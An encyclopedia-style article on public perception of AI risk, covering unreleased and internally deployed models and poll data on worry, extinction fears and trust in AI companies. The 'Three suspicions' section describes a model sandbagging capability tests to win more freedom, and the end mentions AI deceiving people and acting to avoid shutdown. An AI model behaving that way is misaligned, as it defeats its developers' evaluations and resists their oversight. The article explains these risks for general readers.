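# Public perception of AI risk and suspicion of hidden dangerous capabilities

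## Visible products, unreleased models and three kinds of suspicion

Public perception of AI risk is what people outside the field believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do. These harms range from lost jobs and false news to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some people also believe that the companies building AI have something stronger or more dangerous than what they show. That belief has proved wrong in some cases and right in others. In 2026, for example, several companies said openly that they had models stronger than any they offered to the public.

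A model is the trained program inside an AI product. ChatGPT is a website and an app through which people use models from the American company OpenAI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans in almost every intellectual field. Neither has an agreed test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and Google DeepMind's as systems "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar. Surveys also define AGI in different ways, and respondents who aren't given a definition have to use their own.

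### What ChatGPT let people see

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free and open to anyone. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described a conversational program that could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and turn down improper requests. An account of the launch that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog mentions a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. ChatGPT had a million within five days. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*, cited estimates of 100 million users in January 2023.

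Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* reports that OpenAI staff saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of a technology that was already two years old. One of the company's scientists told Heaven that they had not wanted to oversell it as a big advance. ChatGPT was a consumer breakthrough because its release in November 2022 let a very large number of people test for themselves an ability that most of them had at best read about. Specialists had followed the progress over several years, but everybody else encountered it all at once, so it was natural for them to think the technology had advanced suddenly.

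Use has grown ever since. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on stage that weekly users had risen from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The weekly count passed 900 million in February 2026 and was about 1.2 billion in early December, when Faisal (2026) reported it in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Most of these are the company's own counts, and they do not all measure the same thing. For example, the "more than one billion active users" that OpenAI announced in July 2026 covered its programming tool and other services as well as ChatGPT, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more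 than 1 billion active users* (2026).

Those billion people have not all used the same AI. About one in twelve weekly users pays, and developers sell models of differing capability at different prices. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and priced the low-cost one at a fifth of the most capable. Someone who has used only a cheap model may have seen AI that is some way behind what the same company sells openly, apart from anything it may be keeping secret.

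### Why there is always a model the public has not seen

An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained and may use internally but has not made available to the public. When ChatGPT launched, it ran on a version of GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document on the model's risks and OpenAI's tests for them, which dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023. Anyone who suspected in December 2022 that OpenAI had a better model than the one behind ChatGPT was therefore right.

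How much better one model is than another depends on the measure. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a review of the research on ChatGPT, reports that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. It also reports that raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, which means the older model did as well or better on about 30%. A stronger unreleased model can be far ahead of the public one on a hard exam and still be difficult to tell apart from it in ordinary conversation.

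Part of the gap comes from the order of work. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then uses human ratings to make its answers more like those people prefer. It then tests the model, partly by trying to provoke harmful or false output, and each round of tests may lead to changes and another round. For GPT-4, the work after the initial training took about seven months. Even a company with nothing to hide would have this delay, and the model OpenAI had in August 2022 was less finished than the one it released in March 2023. Some developers lengthen the delay with a staged release, making a model available first to selected users and later to everyone.

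Another reason is cost, since the largest model a company can train may be too expensive to run for hundreds of millions of people. One researcher whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep such a model internal, distil it by training a smaller, cheaper model on its outputs, and sell the smaller one. The researcher said companies also have a commercial motive, because competitors can distil a model once they have access to it.

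A company may also deliberately hold a model back, for advantage or for safety. Stix and colleagues set out the argument that a developer whose model can do the work of AI researchers can use it to build the next model sooner, which extends the leading firm's advantage. Selling access would give rivals some of that benefit. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field, Douglas and Krueger a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. This is a forecast from a small group, and the interviewees also named pressures against secrecy: companies need revenue, employees leak, and companies like to boast. The safety motive became prominent in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release.

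Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and some models may only ever be used inside the company. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), think the public has a stake in this even if every released product is safe, because internal models help determine which products come next, and when. Companies often fix a public product when users complain, but people outside the company can't complain about a model they have never encountered.

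An unreleased model may be unknown outside its developer, known only to a regulator or a few testers, or widely known. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it. They also report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026. A Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see those summaries, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders have few ways to check a developer's report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose.

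### Three suspicions

A hidden capability is something an AI system can do that the public has not been shown or told about. It may belong to an unreleased model or to a product that millions already use. Nobody need have hidden it deliberately, because developers keep discovering what their models can do after release. People who say that AI companies are not telling us everything may mean any of three different things.

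People may suspect that developers are holding back a stronger system, as the ChatGPT user of December 2022 did when guessing that a better model existed. The mild form of this suspicion, that a company is some months ahead of its own products, is nearly always correct, for the reasons above. The strong form, that a company already has AGI or a superintelligence and is hiding it, is a different claim and needs its own evidence. People easily move from the mild form to the strong one because every confirmation of the first feels like support for the second.

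They may instead suspect that developers know of dangers in systems already on the market and keep quiet. A parent might believe, for example, that a company's own tests showed its chatbot encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, and that the company sold it unchanged. This suspicion doesn't involve a stronger, unreleased model. People make the same kind of accusation against carmakers over faulty brakes. The company's test results, its incident reports and records of when managers read them would settle the matter.

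Or they may suspect the AI itself. A model might answer badly on purpose in a test of its hacking skill, so that its developer judges it harmless and gives it more freedom. Researchers call this sandbagging. It would be one form of what Stix and colleagues call scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This suspicion is the hardest to answer because the company may be honest but wrong about its model. Publishing every test result would help a lot to settle whether a company had concealed a known danger. It would do much less to ease the fear of a deceptive model, because such a model would be defeating those tests.

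OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it. This confirms the mild form of the first suspicion but has no bearing on the other two. Likewise, finding that a model had deceived its testers would not be evidence that the company had a more powerful unreleased model.

### Suspicion, worry and distrust

All three kinds of suspicion are beliefs about facts. Worry is a feeling about what may happen, and distrust is an expectation that a company will not be honest or will not act in the public's interest. Suspicion, worry and distrust often occur together, but a person can have one without the others. A programmer may assume that OpenAI is testing a better model, look forward to it, and think well of the company. A translator may fear for her living because of what the public chatbot already does, without suspecting that anything is hidden or doubting the developer's honesty. A novelist who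 believes that a company trained its model on his books without permission may distrust the company while thinking that its product is weak and that the talk of danger is a sales pitch.

An early poll shows that the three are only loosely related, and that the results depend heavily on the question. For *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,052 American adults online in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's launch. The share who believed that human-level AGI already existed is 28% in the report's summary but 21% in its body. The difference probably lies in whether the pollsters counted people without an opinion, since a question on human extinction has a similar pair of figures, 19% and 26%, and the higher one covers only those who gave a view. Only 19% of respondents said that AI made them feel scared, while 42% were curious. Yet 56%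 said they were worried about AI when the pollsters put it on a list of dangers for the next fifty years, a difference that could arise without anyone changing their mind between the two questions.

People who believed AGI already existed may have been thinking of a public product rather than a hidden system. When the pollsters asked which abilities would put a machine on a par with human intelligence, 47% named holding a conversation, which ChatGPT could already do. Although 39% felt positive about AI, only 26% thought its developers should decide what people may use it for, so at least some of those who liked the technology did not want to leave that decision to them.

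### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can use a survey to estimate how common an opinion is and, if they repeat the same question, whether it is changing. The best surveys use a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from the population so that they can calculate its sampling error. Many cheaper surveys use an opt-in panel, made up of people who volunteered to take surveys, and weight the answers so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours. Even a perfect sample does not show why people answered as they did. To study causes, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give respondents different texts at random so that they can attribute differences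 in the answers to the texts. These experiments are artificial, because reading one short passage once for a small payment is a poor substitute for seeing months of headlines, and the effect may be gone in a week.

Researchers who study news coverage can count and classify what newspapers and broadcasters published, over many years if necessary, but they cannot tell from the articles alone who read them or what readers made of them. Case records, meaning the documents and testimony about a particular episode, are the only one of these sources that can settle whether a suspicion was true, because they can show what a company had and when it knew. There are few such records, and they are skewed towards episodes that somebody leaked, investigated or confessed to, so well-kept secrets are missing.

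## Surveys of how worried the public is about AI

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that uses probability samples, asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the percentage who chose each answer since 2021.

| Dates of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
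|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It has since stayed within two points of its summer 2023 level, even though later advances in AI have been far larger than the one that made ChatGPT famous. The 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 may be due to chance. The 2021 and 2022 results are less comparable than the others because Pew's 2021 question explained what AI programs do and the later ones did not.

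Pew's surveys cannot show how much of the jump came from people using ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, and how much came from hearing public warnings about AI. Pew's December 2022 interviews began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, and concern was then only one point higher than a year earlier. Pew did not ask again for almost eight months. By then, many more people had tried ChatGPT, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and prominent scientists and executives had warned publicly that AI might threaten humanity.

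Worry also jumped outside America. Ipsos, an international polling company, asks people each year whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data, puts the share who agreed at 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) attributes the sudden change between 2022 and 2023 to ChatGPT and reports little change afterwards. Ipsos, like Pew, cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings, and it has changed its set of countries over the years. But a purely American cause, such as a dispute between the two parties, could hardly have produced the same pattern across about thirty countries.

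### Movement beneath the plateau

Pew's overall figure has stayed about the same since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Results for a single age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are too large to be due to chance.

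The question also limits how much the results can change, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Answers to other kinds of questions have changed more. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

Worry about extinction also fell and then recovered. The pollster YouGov has repeatedly asked American adults how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. The total was 43% that November and 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found it rising again after March 2025. The plateau in Pew's table is in the balance between concern and excitement, so it doesn't show that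 fear of extinction has been steady since 2023.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development. Several pollsters published surveys in the following weeks.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose harm by autonomous AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

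So people who tell pollsters that AI may threaten human survival are more likely to be thinking of a government or terrorist using AI than of an AI turning on its makers. The fear that a model might deceive its developers belongs with the second concern, which 33% of American adults share. That is a large number of people, though this concern is not the main worry for most of the public.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, because CBS News asked about that danger by itself, while Quinnipiac made people choose between it and another danger, even if they worried about both.

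CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that survey, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

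Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, seven months before AP-NORC. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Almost nobody was undecided in AP-NORC's poll. If many of those who say "too fast" had no real opinion and were picking the answer that sounded prudent, one would expect Pew's "not sure" option to have drawn them away. But the share saying "too quickly" was almost the same in both polls, so the undecided seem to have come from people who would otherwise have said that the pace was right or too slow. The comparison is imperfect, though, because opinion may have shifted between the polls.

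Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the news organisation Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September, and 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Some of that 48% would probably have chosen slowing down if the poll had offered it.

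In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from its March poll. Whatever effect the warnings had on beliefs about extinction, they did not noticeably change these expectations.

### How the question changes the answer

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported this as most Americans thinking that AI will destroy humanity one day. But only 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 of them between 29 May and 3 June 2026, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

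Half of the believers are very unlikely to have changed their minds in eight months, especially as other measures showed worry rising over that time. The difference in wording is a better explanation. "Someday" sets no deadline, so it includes the next thousand years as well as the next ten. People may also count the collapse of civilisation as the destruction of humanity but not as extinction. The samples also differed, as one was of registered voters and the other of all adults.

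| Poll | What people were asked about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they are that it will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether it is likely to destroy humanity someday | 53% likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether it is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | What the chance is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate" |
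| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Questions about concern and likelihood measure different things, because people can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely. A respondent who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in a hundred can tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely and sincerely tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because even that chance of extinction is frightening. The 73% and the 27% could both be accurate descriptions of the same public.

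Quinnipiac's wording is also the most inclusive in the table. It asks whether future systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, and such a threat may not end in extinction. Politico's scale more clearly separates what people think is possible from what they think is likely. According to Landymore, 17% of Politico's respondents were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22% said the risk was very small or absent. Roughly three-fifths fell in between, and they probably include people who take the danger seriously but don't know how large it is.

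Some critics think that questions about concern lead people to report more of it. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of YouGov's April 2023 poll, one participant called YouGov reputable but argued that the phrase "how concerned, if at all" probably biased the results. The phrase allows for no concern, but it mentions concern first, and the question describes a catastrophe that many respondents may never have considered. The poll's large sample of 20,810 adults reduces sampling error, but it does not remove bias caused by the question's wording or by the use of an opt-in panel.

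A list of dangers raises the same difficulty, because it suggests worries to people. In the March 2023 poll by Dupont, Wride and colleagues, far more people said they were worried about AI when it appeared on such a list than said that it scared them. An open question, which people answer in their own words, counts only those who think of AI without prompting, so it would be a better guide to how often people think about the danger.

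Lists are still useful for comparing dangers. After its first April 2023 poll, YouGov asked Americans about a list of possible causes of extinction, and at least four of them concerned more people than AI did. In 2026, YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general, not AI specifically, and found 41% concerned that a technology would end the human race. Far more were concerned about problems people can already see around them, with 84% concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance.

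Job loss is the ordinary harm that polls on AI most often measure. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so both may have ranked highest only because they are easy to endorse. Most people also expect the job losses to affect others rather than themselves. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, as reported by MarketingProfs, 72% were not concerned that advances in AI would eliminate their own job or reduce their hours.

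### Who worries

Worry about AI has become more partisan in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Americans of different parties disagree more about whether AI is moving too fast than about whether it could be catastrophic. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for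 Donald Trump saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it.

One possible reason is that people judge AI partly by who is in power. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, as Ortutay and Sanders note, so Republicans who call the pace too fast are disagreeing with their own president. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a shift consistent with this. In late 2024, when a Democrat was president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to have that confidence. None of these polls tested the explanation, and other things also changed between 2024 and 2026.

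Young adults used to be less worried about AI than older adults, but that gap has nearly closed. In 2021 Pew found 31% of adults under 30 more concerned than excited, against 43% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%. On other questions, young adults are now the more worried group. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about AI than people of 60 and over. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) includes a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 that used a scale from very positive to very negative. Of adults under 30, 53% chose a negative answer, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. The youngest group had only 222 people, but the 21-point gap is well beyond sampling error.

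Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and most of their working lives are still ahead of them. But Ipsos (2026) found that, across 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited about AI (56%) as well as the most likely to be nervous about it (52%). These figures add up to more than 100%, so some of them must feel both.

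People who use AI heavily have a better opinion of it than others do. In the Annenberg survey, 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. People who already like AI tend to use it more, so this doesn't show that using it improves their opinion. Rutgers found in August 2026 that daily users were about as worried about AI as Americans overall, at 48% compared with half. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than average to fear that it would end the human race (49% compared with 36%). In 2026, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely as everyone else to tell YouGov that a technology might end humanity (43% compared with 41%). These results suggest that worry about AI doesn't come mainly from unfamiliarity.

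AI experts are more hopeful than the public about how AI will affect ordinary life. The AI Index cites 2024 Pew surveys of American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found through conference papers and talks. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. People who have chosen to work on AI are hardly neutral about whether it will do good, so their optimism doesn't prove the public wrong.

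The public tends to expect slower AI progress than experts do, so expecting faster progress does not explain its worry. A person can underestimate how fast AI will advance and still think it is moving too fast for society to cope with. The AI Index reports on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts and members of the public for predictions about AI. On questions about capabilities, the two groups agreed in 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

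Differences between countries are larger than most of the differences within America. In 2026, 62% of people in Britain said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with a 32-country average of 50%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Only 29% of Britons were excited. In the AI Index's figures for 2025, North American and European countries mostly combined low excitement with high nervousness. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. Excitement and nervousness can also rise together. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two.

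Expectations about jobs may explain some of this contrast. More than 60% of people in India, Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expected it to eliminate jobs. The samples may also contribute, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Ipsos asks about products and services, so its results show that AI products make a smaller share of Indonesians than Britons nervous, but not whether Indonesians are less afraid of extinction.

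### Whether the answers are shallow

Jain points out that only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still left AI out of their top two. People who really believed that AI was about to kill everyone would probably not rank the price of groceries above it. A participant in the discussion of YouGov's 2023 poll made a similar point about climate change, saying that more than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but European green parties had not seen a surge in support. On this view, most respondents react to an alarming sentence that a pollster has just read to them and forget it when the survey ends.

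The main reason to think these answers reflect real opinions is that different polls get similar results. In polls by Pew and AP-NORC, and in one reported in May in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026), between 63% and 71% of respondents said AI is moving too fast. Quinnipiac found that more people expected harm than good from AI, and in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse, according to The Washington Times (2026). People answering at random or making up opinions on the spot would not produce such similar majorities across different samples and question wordings.

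Respondents worry about some AI dangers much more than others, so they are not simply agreeing to be worried about whatever a pollster mentions. They rank misinformation and privacy far above extinction, and human misuse above autonomous agents. When Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, asked Americans about sixteen possible concerns, the suffering of AI systems came clearly last. These differences are more telling than the recurrence of worry across surveys, because even a shallow reaction can recur if the same kind of question provokes it each time.

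The low ranking of AI among political issues is also weaker evidence of low concern than it looks. Voters rank issues partly by what they think a government can do about them, and how soon. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his chief concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill humanity, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI went. Someone who worries about AI but feels unable to control it might well leave it off a list of voting issues.

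Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though this is easy to tell an interviewer because few respondents would notice the delay. Surveys have firmly established that worry about AI outweighs enthusiasm in the United States and that large majorities want a slower pace. The share who fear extinction is much less certain, and any single figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing what question was asked.

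## Surveys of whom the public trusts and what it thinks is kept from it

No representative survey appears to have asked people directly whether companies or governments have AI that is stronger or more dangerous than they admit. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from an American think tank that favours regulating AI, reports how 1,007 likely voters answered 25 questions about AI in June 2026. The questions covered safety tests, off switches, export controls and data centres, but not whether developers were hiding anything. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys from the same year that asked about jobs, privacy, household bills and competition with China, but not about hidden capabilities.

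Other pollsters came closer to measuring suspicion of secret AI by asking about trust. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) asked Americans the question in its title in November. Someone could answer either question without having an opinion about secret AI.

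A direct question would be hard to write. If a pollster asked whether AI companies have stronger models than those they have released, the correct answer in December 2026 would be yes, because several companies have said so. A high figure would partly measure how many people follow the news. To measure suspicion, the pollster would have to ask about something the companies deny or have never mentioned, such as a finished superintelligence or test results showing that a product already on sale is dangerous. A secret model, a concealed danger and an AI that deceives its own developers would each need a separate question. The pollster would also have to offer a "don't know" option, since many people will never have thought about it.

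Without such a survey, the evidence is indirect and comes from surveys about whether AI companies are candid, what AI can already do, and whom people trust.

### Whether people think AI companies are candid

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, comes closest to a direct measure of what the public thinks is kept from it. On 6 May 2026, the company asked 1,048 American adults about 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements on American AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", while 33% agreed that they "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks".

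At most 46% agreed with either statement, so at least 54% agreed with neither, and many of them may have had no opinion. The other 87% therefore can't all be counted as thinking the companies are hiding risks. All the favourable statements had fairly low support, and the most popular, that AI companies make information easier to access, won the agreement of only 31%. But candour was near the bottom of the list, ahead only of the statement that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, at 12%.

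A company can also downplay a concern without hiding any facts. If it calls predictions of mass unemployment exaggerated, it is downplaying them, but everyone can still read the predictions and judge for themselves. The 33% therefore includes people who think companies are too dismissive of widely known dangers, as well as people who think companies know of dangers nobody else does.

One older survey asked about withholding information, though not about AI. *Conspiracy Theories, Misinformation, COVID-19, and the 2020 Election* (Cox and Halpin, 2020) reports that 40% of Americans thought technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon often withheld information important to public health or welfare. The figures for other institutions were similar, at 48% for the federal government, 47% for drug companies, and 39% each for fossil fuel companies and major news organisations. This suggests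 that much of the suspicion was a general attitude to large institutions.

Whom people suspected also depended on their politics. Among Republicans, 53% thought technology companies often withheld such information, compared with 29% of Democrats. For oil, gas and coal companies, the figures were 24% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats. The survey took place during a pandemic and an election campaign, so the exact numbers may not apply to 2026. But it shows that suspicion of technology companies was already common two years before ChatGPT. If a survey today found that 40% of Americans were suspicious of AI companies, AI would not necessarily be the cause.

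Edelman, a public relations company, has asked whom people trust to tell the truth about AI. According to Fortune (2025), people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or a government leader. This question addresses candour more directly than most questions on trust do. But the ratio doesn't show how many people thought executives were lying, and Edelman sells companies advice on how to win trust. People may also trust a friend to be honest about AI while knowing that the friend doesn't know what OpenAI is testing.

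AIPI found that 69% of likely voters supported a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks, and 14% opposed it. Support was almost the same among Democrats (68%) and Republicans (70%). Before answering, respondents read that non-disclosure agreements prevent many employees from speaking out, and that supporters of the bill consider employees "often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems". They also read the case against the bill, but both sides' arguments imply that employees may have something to reveal. Some respondents may have first encountered that idea in the poll. Others may have supported the bill as a precaution, without believing that companies are hiding dangers.

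### What people think AI can already do

People's idea of a hidden capability depends on what they think the public products can do. In the March 2023 poll by Dupont, Wride and colleagues for the research company Public First, up to 28% of Americans thought human-level AI already existed. A month later, according to Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, a majority believed AI tools could reach the "singularity", which the pollsters defined as the point where AGI exceeds human intelligence.

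Wording probably explains much of the difference. Morning Consult (2023) told respondents that some technology companies had claimed their AI showed signs of AGI, and that Elon Musk and others wanted a pause. It then asked whether existing tools were "capable of" achieving AGI. Someone who had just read about these claims had a reason to say yes. "Capable of" achieving AGI may also mean that a tool could become AGI one day, which is much easier to believe than that it already has.

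Two-thirds of the people in Morning Consult's poll said they had never used AI tools. Those who used them at least weekly were more likely than others to be concerned that current systems could achieve AGI. Morning Consult suggested this was because regular users had more often seen AI make things up and claim to be human. They may also have been impressed by what the tools did well, or have started using them because they already expected a lot of AI.

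YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* later reported that the share of Americans who said AI was better at thinking than humans was four points larger than the share who said it was worse. The margin was 27 points when AI was compared with the average high school student and 45 points when it was compared with the average toddler.

These are all beliefs about AI in general or about products that anyone can use, so they are not evidence that people suspect a hidden system. They could still contribute to that suspicion. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is already as clever as a person may suppose that if OpenAI gives this away free, it must have something superhuman in reserve.

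Many people also don't know what AI companies say openly. In a later poll by Public First, 44% of Americans said they had been unaware that leading AI labs aim to create superintelligence, and 23% thought that trying to create it was a good idea. Several of these companies have talked publicly about this aim for years, but a person who first hears of it in 2026 may well feel that the companies kept it quiet.

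The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what American adults knew about AI's abilities. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. People who scored high on the whole test were more likely than others to think that the risks of expert-level or superhuman AI were a good reason not to develop it.

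This last result might mean that knowledge makes people more cautious, or that people who are already worried read more about AI deceiving people. The Institute has a position on the subject and chose which facts to test, so the scores are not a neutral measure of how well people understand AI. But they do show that a majority either underrated the evidence of deception or didn't know about it. Those people are missing one of researchers' main reasons for suspecting that a model is hiding its abilities.

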